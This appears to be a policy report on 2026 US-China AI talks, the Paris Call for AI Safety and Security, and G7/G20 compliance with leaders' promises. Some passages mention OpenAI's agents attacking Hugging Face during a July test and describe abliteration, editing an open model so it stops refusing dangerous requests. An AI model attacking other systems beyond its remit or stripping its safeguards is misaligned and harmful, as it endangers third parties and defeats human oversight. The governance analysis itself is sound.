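The day before the Beijing summit in May 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) gave a reason a new dialogue might succeed where earlier ones had failed. The latest American models had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would soon be able to do the same. Criminals could misuse either country's models against targets anywhere. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) also described a shared worry about terrorists and criminal gangs. Each government can act on that worry without trusting the other's intentions.

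The week after the summit, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, confirmed that the two presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to The Standard. Xi and Biden had made a similar agreement two and a half years earlier. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* nevertheless counted the new institutions among the summit's "profound yet less eye-catching achievements".

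In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng the weekend before Xi's state visit in September and called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called it the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

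The heads of delegation therefore ranked far higher than those in Geneva. In 2024 the White House sent specialists in technology and security, whereas Bessent and He run the trade negotiations. They can settle tariffs and chip sales in the same meeting as AI, but neither commands the armed forces or the agencies that test models.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

The White House published its account late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

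| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | They agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

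Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House claimed both leaders had agreed to use the term, but that the State Council used "AI" in its account of the agreement. The name has little practical importance, but the mismatch is a reason for caution about any agreement that only one government has described.

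The dates also differ slightly, so a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn. The first meeting had already taken place, according to the Commerce Ministry's count.

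### Whether the November exchange took place

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the governments counted that meeting as the next exchange, they kept the promise under either wording.

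Other reports suggested that a separate meeting was planned. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a round for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade mechanism. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, a caption in Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. In the accompanying article, Gilad Abiri proposed that the talks turn to what developers must do before they release a system.

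As of 1 December, neither government appears to have announced that the round took place, so both the round and who led each side are unconfirmed. Bessent and He are the most likely heads of delegation because they led the September round.

A few days' silence is weak evidence that the governments missed the date. The Commerce Ministry did not mention September's weekend talks until a Thursday press conference. It was quicker to report on a working group on agriculture, which met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, doing so the following day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Trump and Xi had agreed to create the Board of Trade, the group's parent body, at the same May summit that launched the AI dialogue.

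The same two presidents made both promises, so rank cannot explain why the trade board has produced more than the AI dialogue. The board had a more definite task, which was to agree tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The AI dialogue has so far had only to "exchange views", which its members can do without producing anything the public would notice.

### A channel for incidents that nobody has defined

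Stan reports that before the Washington summit, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. Neither published account of the agreement includes that threshold or any other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

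In his November speech, Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish the channel, which suggests that it was not yet in use. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). There is no public evidence that it has started working since. The channel is best treated as a plan because it has no announced operator and no known test, though the governments may have settled the details in private.

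If the September wording had applied in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American officials would first have needed to hear about the attack from the companies. They would then have had to judge whether a breach at one private firm threatened national security, and how much to tell Beijing about a weakness in American systems. They could have told Beijing nothing without breaking any promise.

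The channel would be more useful if an AI agent of unknown origin attacked a Chinese power grid. Beijing might suspect Washington, and both governments would want to talk before anyone retaliated. They would need a working line and someone to answer it more than a definition. This is close to Bessent's stated purpose for the dialogue, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Routine reporting would require more of both sides, because the country embarrassed by an incident would have to choose to disclose it.

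Asia Society argues that both governments lack the "bureaucratic scaffolding" to develop and carry out agreements on AI. A president can quickly promise a channel between the two governments, but someone has to choose the office that runs it, allow its staff to share sensitive information, and require companies to report to them.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent ranked the agreement among the major achievements of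 Trump's trip.

The understanding does not appear in any written statement that followed the talks, according to VOA. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Frudd (2026) asked the White House for more detail for *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* but had received no reply by publication.

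China's account was more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported (quoted in Rediff, 2026). The foreign ministry's report of the meeting did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Chinese wording is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it, because a government can want AI under human control in general without accepting a rule for its armed forces.

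In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. The two positions are consistent, because other countries cannot invoke an unwritten understanding.

### What nobody can check without a text

Bessent described the understanding in more than one way. At one point in the interview he said humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

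If a general approves an attack and 200 drones then choose their own targets, the general has complied with the narrower version, because a person was involved in launching the operation. The broader version might require a person to take part in each choice of target, in which case the same attack would break it 200 times. The broader version would also cover a raid by three drones, but the narrower one might not, because nobody has decided how large an operation must be to count as major.

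The word "involved" is similarly vague. It could describe an officer who studies the evidence for an hour or one who approves whatever the system recommends within two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on the machine's recommendations. He said that China's army had sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. That aim would give it a reason to make human approval as brief as possible.

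A written text could settle these questions, and it would also show whether Xi had accepted the same rule as Trump. But it would not by itself show whether either army was obeying the rule. A strike that a person approved can look the same from outside as one that software started. To tell them apart, a government would need records from the weapon or the command system, which neither country would readily show the other. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The 2024 nuclear statement has the same weakness, though both sides at least know which decision it covers.

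The Shenzhen understanding probably creates no legal obligation either. International law does not require every agreement to be in writing, and in the Nuclear Tests case the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements bound it. But the French president had himself announced a specific course of action. Trump's phrase "joint guardrails" is far vaguer, and the details come from a Treasury secretary's description of a conversation. A court that reads such statements restrictively would find little basis for an obligation.

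A US law could make the American half of the promise easier to check. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability as the American military adopts AI, but Congress has passed neither. In September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would expand the use of AI and drones. Neither country's military appears to have published orders on how to apply what the presidents agreed in Shenzhen.

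### Whether such talks depend on the leaders

The United States and China have begun official talks on AI only after their presidents agreed to hold them. The Geneva round came six months after Biden met Xi in San Francisco, and the September 2026 round came four months after Trump met Xi in Beijing. A minister might struggle to start such talks alone, because in both governments AI involves defence, trade, technology and foreign policy. This supports the idea that rank matters because it brings authority over ministries. But there are only two cases, and aides may have arranged the talks before the presidents announced them.

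The pause between the rounds is the main evidence that leaders' promises lapse. Officials met in May 2024 and not again until September 2026, 28 months later. The change of president probably lengthened the gap but does not fully explain it, because Biden was still in office for the first eight months. He and Xi met again in that period, yet their governments did not hold a second round. When the talks resumed, both governments presented them as new.

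The United States and China fought a trade war in the spring of 2025 and agreed to a truce that October. They now hold their AI talks through the arrangements for managing that truce, which gives the talks staff, regular meetings and ministers with a stake in their survival. However, a dispute over tariffs or minerals could also stop the AI talks. The truce is due to end on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia, citing the Financial Times.

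A dispute over chips in the weeks around the Shenzhen summit was a small test of relations between the United States and China. On 16 November the American Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the rules violated understandings between the two presidents, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). On 1 December the ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI, HK01 reported. But Xi still met Trump, and Beijing extended its pause on a ban on mineral exports to the United States.

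Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* suggests that Beijing is relying on Xi's rapport with Trump to get through such disputes. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told the newspaper that different American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient. Good relations between the presidents may therefore protect the dialogue from their own governments' actions. Those relations did not stop an American department, three days before the presidents met, from taking a step that Beijing regards as a breach. A president's authority over ministries affects follow-through only when he uses it, and Trump may well have approved the new rules.

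The United States and China appear to need their leaders to open official talks, but the leaders' agreement has not been enough to keep the talks going. The 2023 promise led to one meeting of officials, and the 2026 promises have so far led to one confirmed meeting of ministers. Two episodes are too few to show how often promises outlast the leaders who made them, but researchers have studied that question in the much longer record of the G7 and G20. The dialogue would be easier to continue under another president if it had written terms and named offices on each side ran the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the trade truce expires.

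## The Paris Call of November 2026: leaders and companies sign, the largest powers do not

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety on 9 November 2026, ten days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Heads of government and companies signed a single text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. At the Seoul summit, leaders, ministers and companies had each produced their own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part for the United States, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

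The Paris Call has no deadline or budget, and it assigns nobody to check what the signatories do. But a few of its promises are specific enough for an outsider to see whether a signatory has kept them.

### Who took part and who signed

About 50 people took part, most of them by video. The Élysée, the French president's office, named the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Officials from the United Nations and the OECD joined them, as did executives from seven companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI. The meeting followed up on talks between leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian in June. The news agency dpa-AFX noted in *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* that nobody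 on the list represented the EU, although EU law regulates AI in three of the countries that signed.

Canada and the Netherlands published different lists of signatories. Canada's appears in *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), and the Netherlands' in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026).

| List | Governments | Companies |
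|---|---|---|
| Canada, 9 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Netherlands, 10 November | The same six, plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone | The same, without Sakana AI |

The best count of governments is nine, from the Dutch list, because that list is later and Canada described its own as still being updated. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still gave six countries and ten companies on the evening of 10 November, matching the Canadian list. Nine companies appear on both lists. The tenth, Sakana AI, is only on the Canadian list. It may have withdrawn, or the Dutch government may have left it out by mistake.

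The Canadian list also has four civil society signatories: Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, the French institute Ifri, AI Safety Connect, and SaferAI, which graded the companies' safety frameworks in 2025.

Unlike the New Delhi declaration, the Paris Call does not describe itself as voluntary or non-binding. The nine heads of government who signed it had the authority to bind their states, but very probably did not do so. They signed alongside companies and charities, and the text has no clause on ratification or entry into force. Most of its promises would also be too vague for a court to apply.

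### American companies without the American government

The United States appears to have given no public reason for not signing. Its refusal was predictable after Trump's speech to the UN in September. The Élysée did not name China among the participants. Google and Meta had both signed the Seoul commitments but did not sign this time, apparently without public explanation.

Macron wrote that he had "secured commitments from everyone on three priorities", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The signatories made these commitments, but some others at the meeting did not.

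The Paris Call still covers some of the most advanced American developers, because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed for themselves. No Chinese company signed. The American companies' signatures only partly make up for their government's unwillingness to sign. For example, an OpenAI employee in San Francisco gains no new official channel for reporting a danger, because only governments can provide one and the American government promised nothing.

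All eight leaders who joined Macron signed, but the United States, the only country represented by a minister, did not. As at the earlier summits, the governments had probably decided whether to sign before the meeting. If Trump had taken part instead of Bessent, he would presumably have refused too.

### What the verbs commit the signatories to

Others can hold a signatory to its promise if it "commits" to publish something, but not if it only "recognizes the value" of publishing, which is an opinion. The Paris Call contains both kinds of wording, often in the same paragraph. The last two columns of the table are judgements based on the text.

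| Subject | Who must act | Verb | How exact | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluating models | Governments, researchers, developers | "are committed to establishing" | Names the main dangers; no author or date | Yes, if they publish it |
| Evaluation results and a shared repository | All signatories | "agree to publish" | Fairly exact, but excludes "sensitive" findings | Yes |
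| National safety standards | All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Depends on each country's standards | Only where standards exist |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" | Vague | No action promised |
| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | No format or deadline | Partly |
| Independent evaluation | Developers | commit to "support", "where appropriate" | Vague | Hardly |
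| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "commit to implement" | Covers training and internal use; no trigger | Only from inside the company |
| Removal of safeguards | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | Vague | No action promised |
| Internal governance | Developers | "are committed to working on" | Vague | Partly |
| Serious incidents | All signatories | "recognize the value" of better reporting | Vague | No action promised |
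| Channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" | Fairly exact; no date | Yes |

**Evaluation.** The common framework would cover loss of human control and the misuse of models for cyber attacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories want it to build on existing frameworks and see a role for the network of AI safety institutes that leaders proposed at Seoul. The repository is the most concrete product in the text. It "could encompass" test methods, benchmarking tools and stress test results, but the signatories did not decide who would host it or what it must contain. They themselves judge which of their findings are too sensitive to publish.

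**Responsibility.** The strongest promise in the text is "strict compliance" with "rigorous safety standards". It applies only to standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so a company has nothing to comply with where an authority has done neither. The promise is also made by "we", so it is unclear whether a government or a developer would be at fault if a model failed to meet the standards.

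Developers support outside evaluation in the Paris Call only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could meet those terms without changing what it does. In September, Macron had told the UN that countries must build their own capacity to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). But the Paris Call gives auditors no right of access, so they would still depend on the companies' cooperation.

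The shutdown promise is stronger because it covers training and internal use, which the Council of Europe's convention mostly exempts. It would apply to a test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. But developers promise only to have a shutdown mechanism, and the text does not specify when they must use it. The promise also covers only operations "within their control", and a company that has released a model's weights for anyone to download can no longer switch off the copies.

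The clause on removing safeguards also covers those copies. One method is abliteration, in which a user edits the model itself so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developers acknowledged this risk and the importance of addressing it without losing the benefits of open models, but promised no specific measures.

In September, Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for incident reporting or notification systems. The text their companies signed in November is weaker. The signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" in general, but on serious incidents they only recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". OpenAI and Hugging Face, which were on opposite sides of the July attack, both signed, but neither accepted a duty to report a future attack.

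Some accounts of the meeting describe firmer commitments than the text contains. ABC Color, working from the Élysée's announcement, reports that officials committed to clarifying who is liable for large-scale damage, but in the text they only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that do so.

The published versions also differ by one word. All list matters on which the signatories agreed that results were urgently needed, including transparency and incident reporting. The Canadian version omits "verification", which appears in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version. The omission has little practical effect, because the signatories don't promise to verify anything.

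### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The Paris text builds on efforts including the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched at UN headquarters on 21 September 2026. Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of the United States and China did not endorse it. Neither did those of Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

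Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes the leaders' three requests. They asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for the evaluators to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. And they asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

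The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described this as a call for binding safety measures. The call is not itself binding and does not specify the thresholds.

Finland, Norway, Canada, Bahrain and the Netherlands backed both texts. The Paris Call added France, Britain, Japan and, most importantly, the companies, but it contains no mandatory testing before release, no capability thresholds and no proposal for a UN institution. It is not clear whether the new signatories insisted on these omissions. Still, the September leaders could freely ask for mandatory tests because the companies were not signing their text, while in Paris the companies had to accept every line that applied to them.

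### Whether the text lacks teeth

According to Stanciuc, the Paris Call sets no shared risk limits, and CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, objects that it lacks enforcement power. CeSIA had earlier helped organise a global appeal for "red lines" on AI. The appeal's supporters wanted binding international rules rather than voluntary pledges, according to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*.

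CeSIA is right about the wording. Suppose a developer discovers during training that its new model can break into the control systems of power companies. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer would have to stop if this risk exceeded its own threshold and no safeguard could reduce it. Under the Paris Call, it would have to disclose the risk and have a way of shutting the model down, but it could carry on. Libnanews (2026) noted that the Élysée's announcement mentioned neither a timetable nor sanctions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questioned how much the promises could achieve without the United States and China.

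No signatory appears to have answered CeSIA directly. They could reply that the Paris Call cites the Seoul commitments and adds to them, so the five companies that signed both (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) still have their earlier promises to keep. But as of late 2025 Mistral AI had still not published its Seoul framework, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

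Two laboratories cannot apply the same limit on a model's hacking ability if they measure that ability differently, so a common evaluation framework is a sensible place to start. Macron seems to see regulation as coming in stages. In an interview mainly about protecting children, he spoke of creating the beginnings of regulation for frontier AI and said France would push for European rules, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). But some signatories may not want common limits to follow. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways, Libnanews reported.

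### What would count as follow-through

With no dates in the text, a signatory that has done nothing can always claim to be working on it. Some results would nevertheless be easy to recognise:

- a public repository containing evaluation results from several developers in the same format;
- a common framework for evaluating models that at least some of the companies use;
- a named office in each of the nine countries where employees of AI companies can report dangers in confidence;
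- an agreed classification of serious incidents, and then a report that uses it;
- a developer's account of how its shutdown mechanism works, preferably after an outsider has tested it.

Some of these could happen without the Paris Call. The safety institutes already work together on testing methods, and many developers publish model cards. The New Delhi summit's Trusted AI Commons already collects tools and benchmarks, so a repository of only those would add little. Comparable results from competing companies would be new, and it would be reasonable to give the Paris Call some credit for them.

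By early December 2026 the only visible step was the longer list of governments. There was no sign of the repository, the evaluation framework or an agreed incident classification, though four weeks is too short to draw conclusions. Macron, Stubb and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, met again at the Élysée on 2 December, but the projects companies presented there were about chips, computing power and industrial uses of AI, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute, according to Libnanews.

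The same nine leaders signed every promise, but some promises need more of a leader's authority than others. A government's AI institute could add its results to a repository largely on its own, while whistleblower channels may need the justice and labour ministries and, in some countries, a new law. If a leader's authority over ministries matters, both promises should progress. If only the repository appears, the leaders' signatures probably added little to what the institutes could have done without them.

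## Do promises made by leaders get kept more often? The record of the G7 and G20

The Group of Seven (G7) has the longest graded record of voluntary promises by national leaders. The leaders of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States meet every year with the European Union, and the first summit was in 1975. Researchers also grade the promises of the G20, which adds China, India, Russia, Brazil and other large economies. Neither group makes treaties at its summits, so their promises, like the AI declarations from Bletchley Park and New Delhi, are not legally binding.

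The G7 Research Group, a network of students, scholars and professionals based at the University of Toronto, has published grades every year since 1996 on whether governments keep their summit promises. Governments do at least something about most of the promises it grades. The grades are much less useful for judging whether rank matters, because every G7 member sends its leader.

### How the Toronto group grades a promise

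Each member gets +1 for keeping a promise fully or almost fully, 0 for work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or doing the opposite. The graders average these scores and convert the average to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100.

While Russia belonged to the group, there were nine members to grade, counting the EU. If five of them kept a promise, three made a start and one failed, the average would be (5 + 0 − 1) ÷ 9, or +0.44. The percentage would be (0.44 + 1) ÷ 2 × 100, or 72 per cent.

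Only five of the nine members, or 56 per cent, fully kept the promise that scored 72 per cent. The score is higher because it gives half credit for partial compliance, so it would be 50 per cent even if all nine had only made a start. The latest grades show the same gap. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the eight members an average of 80 per cent on 20 promises from the 2025 summit in Canada. Of the 160 grades behind that average, 106 are for full compliance, 45 for partial compliance and 9 for failure, so members fully kept their promises about two thirds of the time.

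Graders follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). They normally count only what a government did after the summit, but they don't have to show that the summit caused it. A government that drafts a law in spring, attends a summit in June and passes the law in autumn can get full marks. If graders search thoroughly and find no evidence, they record a failure, so a government that publishes little may score worse than one that does the same things and reports them.

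### Scores over fifty years

Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, puts average compliance from 1975 to 2025 at 78 per cent if each graded promise counts equally, and at 71 per cent if each year does. The averages in the table count each graded year equally.

| Summits | Average compliance | Promises graded |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1981 | 54% | 7 |
| 1982–1988 | 43% | 10 |
| 1989–1995 | 67% | 19 |
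| 1996–2002 | 73% | 131 |
| 2003–2010 | 77% | 224 |
| 2011–2018 | 78% | 230 |
| 2019–2025 | 87% | 179 |

The first three rows are weak evidence because they cover few promises, most of them about climate change. From 1996 the sample is larger and broader, and the scores still rise.

However, the group grades only about a tenth of what leaders promise, and it prefers promises that are clear, measurable and possible to act on within a year. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) covered 20 of the 469 promises from that summit. Vague and long-term promises are therefore probably underrepresented, and part of the rise could come from changes in which promises the group selects.

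The group's own publications also differ by a few points, so small changes from one year to the next mean little. For the 2022 summit, for example, Kirton's table has 85 per cent, while van Nieuwstadt and Goheen give 90.

### Why an early study found only 32 per cent

The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels graded 209 promises from the economic communiqués of the first fifteen summits, held from 1975 to 1989. The average grade was +0.317. In *G8 Summits and Compliance* (1999), Kokotsis and Daniels present this as 32 per cent and conclude that governments delivered roughly a third of what they had promised.

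Much of the contrast between 32 and 78 per cent comes from the scale. Under the Toronto formula, +0.317 becomes 66 per cent rather than 32. Kirton acknowledges that this is higher than his averages for most of the same period. The Toronto group used to print raw scores as percentages too. Its *G7/8 Compliance Assessments, Overall and by Issue, 1996-2002* (2003), published when it was called the G8 Research Group, gave +36.2 per cent for 1996–97, which would be 68 per cent today.

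The methods also measure different things. Von Furstenberg and Daniels mostly graded economic results, and could give any score between −1 and +1. The Toronto group mostly grades what governments do. If a government promised to reduce inflation and raised taxes to do so, but inflation went up, the Toronto group could give it credit for acting, while the economists would give it a negative score. Von Furstenberg and Daniels's average scores were high for promises on trade (+0.73) and energy (+0.66) but only +0.22 for inflation, which depends on many things besides government action.

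The early study by von Furstenberg and Daniels did more than the Toronto grades to distinguish ambitious promises from routine ones. It compared the promises with OECD economic forecasts from around the time of each summit, as a rough guide to what would have happened anyway. If summits had no ambition and no effect, the scores should average about zero. The average in their table, +0.307 over 203 scores, was more than four standard errors above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They concluded that the promises were ambitious and that governments kept them, though weakly. But a government could have beaten the forecast because of a policy it would have adopted without the summit.

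### Equal rank and unequal records

Every G7 member sends its leader, yet some keep their promises much better than others. The first column of scores in the table shows von Furstenberg and Daniels's results, converted to the Toronto scale. The second shows Scott's (2026) scores on 22 promises about digital technology and AI, from *G7 France*. The last column's scores come from van Nieuwstadt and Goheen.

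| Member | Economic promises, 1975–1989 | Digital and AI promises | All graded promises, 2025 summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Not graded | 88% | 95% |
| Canada | 70% | 86% | 93% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 90% | 90% |
| Germany | 67% | 76% | 78% |
| Italy | 64% | 51% | 78% |
| France | 62% | 76% | 73% |
| United States | 62% | 76% | 73% |
| Japan | 63% | 71% | 65% |

Britain and Canada lead the other countries in all three columns, even though the graders differed and the leaders served decades apart. Rank cannot explain these gaps of up to 39 percentage points, because the delegations had the same rank. The size of the economy does not appear to explain them either, since von Furstenberg and Daniels found no significant correlation with it.

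Administrative differences may explain some of the gap. Kokotsis and Daniels reported in 1999 that Canada's foreign ministry had a permanent office that prepared for each summit and followed up on it all year, while the United States had no equivalent. An American official told them that after a summit "the energy falls off dramatically".

Compliance varies even more in the G20. After an emergency summit on Covid-19 in March 2020, the Toronto group graded what members did in the first two months to keep eleven promises. Germany scored 95 per cent, China 73, the United States 59 and Mexico 50.

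The G7 scored 97 per cent for keeping its promises on AI and digital technology from the 2023 summit and 94 per cent for those from 2024, according to Scott. Six such promises from 2025 averaged 83 per cent by December of that year and about 91 per cent in the final grades. Most AI summits have achieved much less, but the G7's promises were of a different kind. Two of the six were mainly about AI, and each scored 88 per cent. Leaders promised in one to sustain investment in programmes that help small businesses adopt AI, and in the other to use AI in energy systems. Governments with an industrial policy already had good reasons to do both, so success on these promises is weak evidence about whether governments would keep a promise to restrain their own companies.

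### Ministers, deadlines and named institutions

Ella Kokotsis examined 83 promises on the environment and development that the United States and Canada made at G7 summits from 1988 to 1995. On the Toronto scale, the two countries scored about 91 per cent on assistance to Russia and 87 on developing countries' debt, but only 67 on climate change and 44 on biodiversity.

Finance ministries handled the first two subjects. They had money, experience and established procedures, and their ministers met regularly as a G7 group. They could also act through the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where G7 countries hold a large share of the votes. Environment ministries were newer and poorer, and had to work through United Nations bodies in which each country has one vote. Their compliance improved from 1992, when the G7 environment ministers began to meet. The Earth Summit in Rio de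 Janeiro produced treaties on climate and biodiversity the same year, so it is hard to tell whether the meetings or the summit helped.

The timing of ministers' meetings may matter as well. Nicholas Bayne, a former British diplomat, told Kokotsis that meetings soon after a summit do most to encourage compliance. He thought meetings beforehand can shape the agenda but may not help governments carry it out. Most AI summits have had no regular ministers' meeting to follow them, so a text is not taken up again until the next summit, a year or more later.

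The Global Governance Program has identified more than twenty features of a promise's wording that might encourage compliance, which it calls "compliance catalysts". They include numerical targets, deadlines, sums of money and the name of an organisation to do the work. The evidence for some of them is modest. In *G7 France*, Pirzada (2026) reports that climate promises with a deadline scored 76 per cent and those that mentioned the UN climate convention scored 79. Both are close to the 78 per cent average for promises on all subjects. Von Furstenberg and Daniels found that promises of a specific policy measure under a government's control scored slightly lower than promises of an economic result, contrary to a common conjecture, although there were only ten promises of specific measures.

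Even with larger samples, it is hard to work out what causes compliance. *Raising Compliance with G20 Commitments* uses a regression to test eight possible influences on 5,407 compliance grades from summits between 2008 and 2018. Those grades cover only 277 promises, each scored for about twenty members. A deadline is the same for every member that made the promise, so the evidence on deadlines comes from 277 cases rather than 5,407. Officials also choose which promises get deadlines. They may add deadlines they already know they can meet, in which case deadlines would predict compliance without causing it.

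### Whether it helps to send the leader

Kokotsis and Daniels argue that leaders' presence gives a promise extra weight because no higher official at home can overrule them and their personal involvement makes the subject a priority for the government. This is the authority hypothesis. Officials whom Kokotsis interviewed broadly agreed that political direction was important. But her grades come from two countries that both sent their leaders every year, so she could not compare leaders' promises with promises made by lower-ranking officials.

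The authors recommended keeping foreign and finance ministers at the summit rather than having leaders meet alone, partly because ministers can warn a leader against a promise that the government cannot keep. A leader can also tell them on the spot to find the money for a promise. In their account, rank helps when the delegation includes people who know how to carry out the decision.

The G7's later record cannot be used to compare summits that leaders attended with summits they missed, because all its leaders have attended every annual summit since 1975, according to Kirton. The G20 is more useful, since six leaders, including Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin, skipped its November 2025 summit in South Africa. Researchers could check whether each government better keeps the promises made at summits its leader attended.

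They would still need to know why the leader stayed away. Trump was in open dispute with the South African government, and poor American follow-through could reflect that. Putin's absence may be weaker evidence of Russia's interest in the agenda, because the International Criminal Court has issued a warrant for his arrest and South Africa, a member of the court, would have been obliged to detain him.

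Researchers should also leave out leaders' promises to attend a future summit. For these, the Toronto group gives a country +1 if its leader goes, 0 if a deputy goes and −1 if it sends a lower official or nobody. Including those grades would make rank appear to predict compliance because the scoring rule defines compliance by rank.

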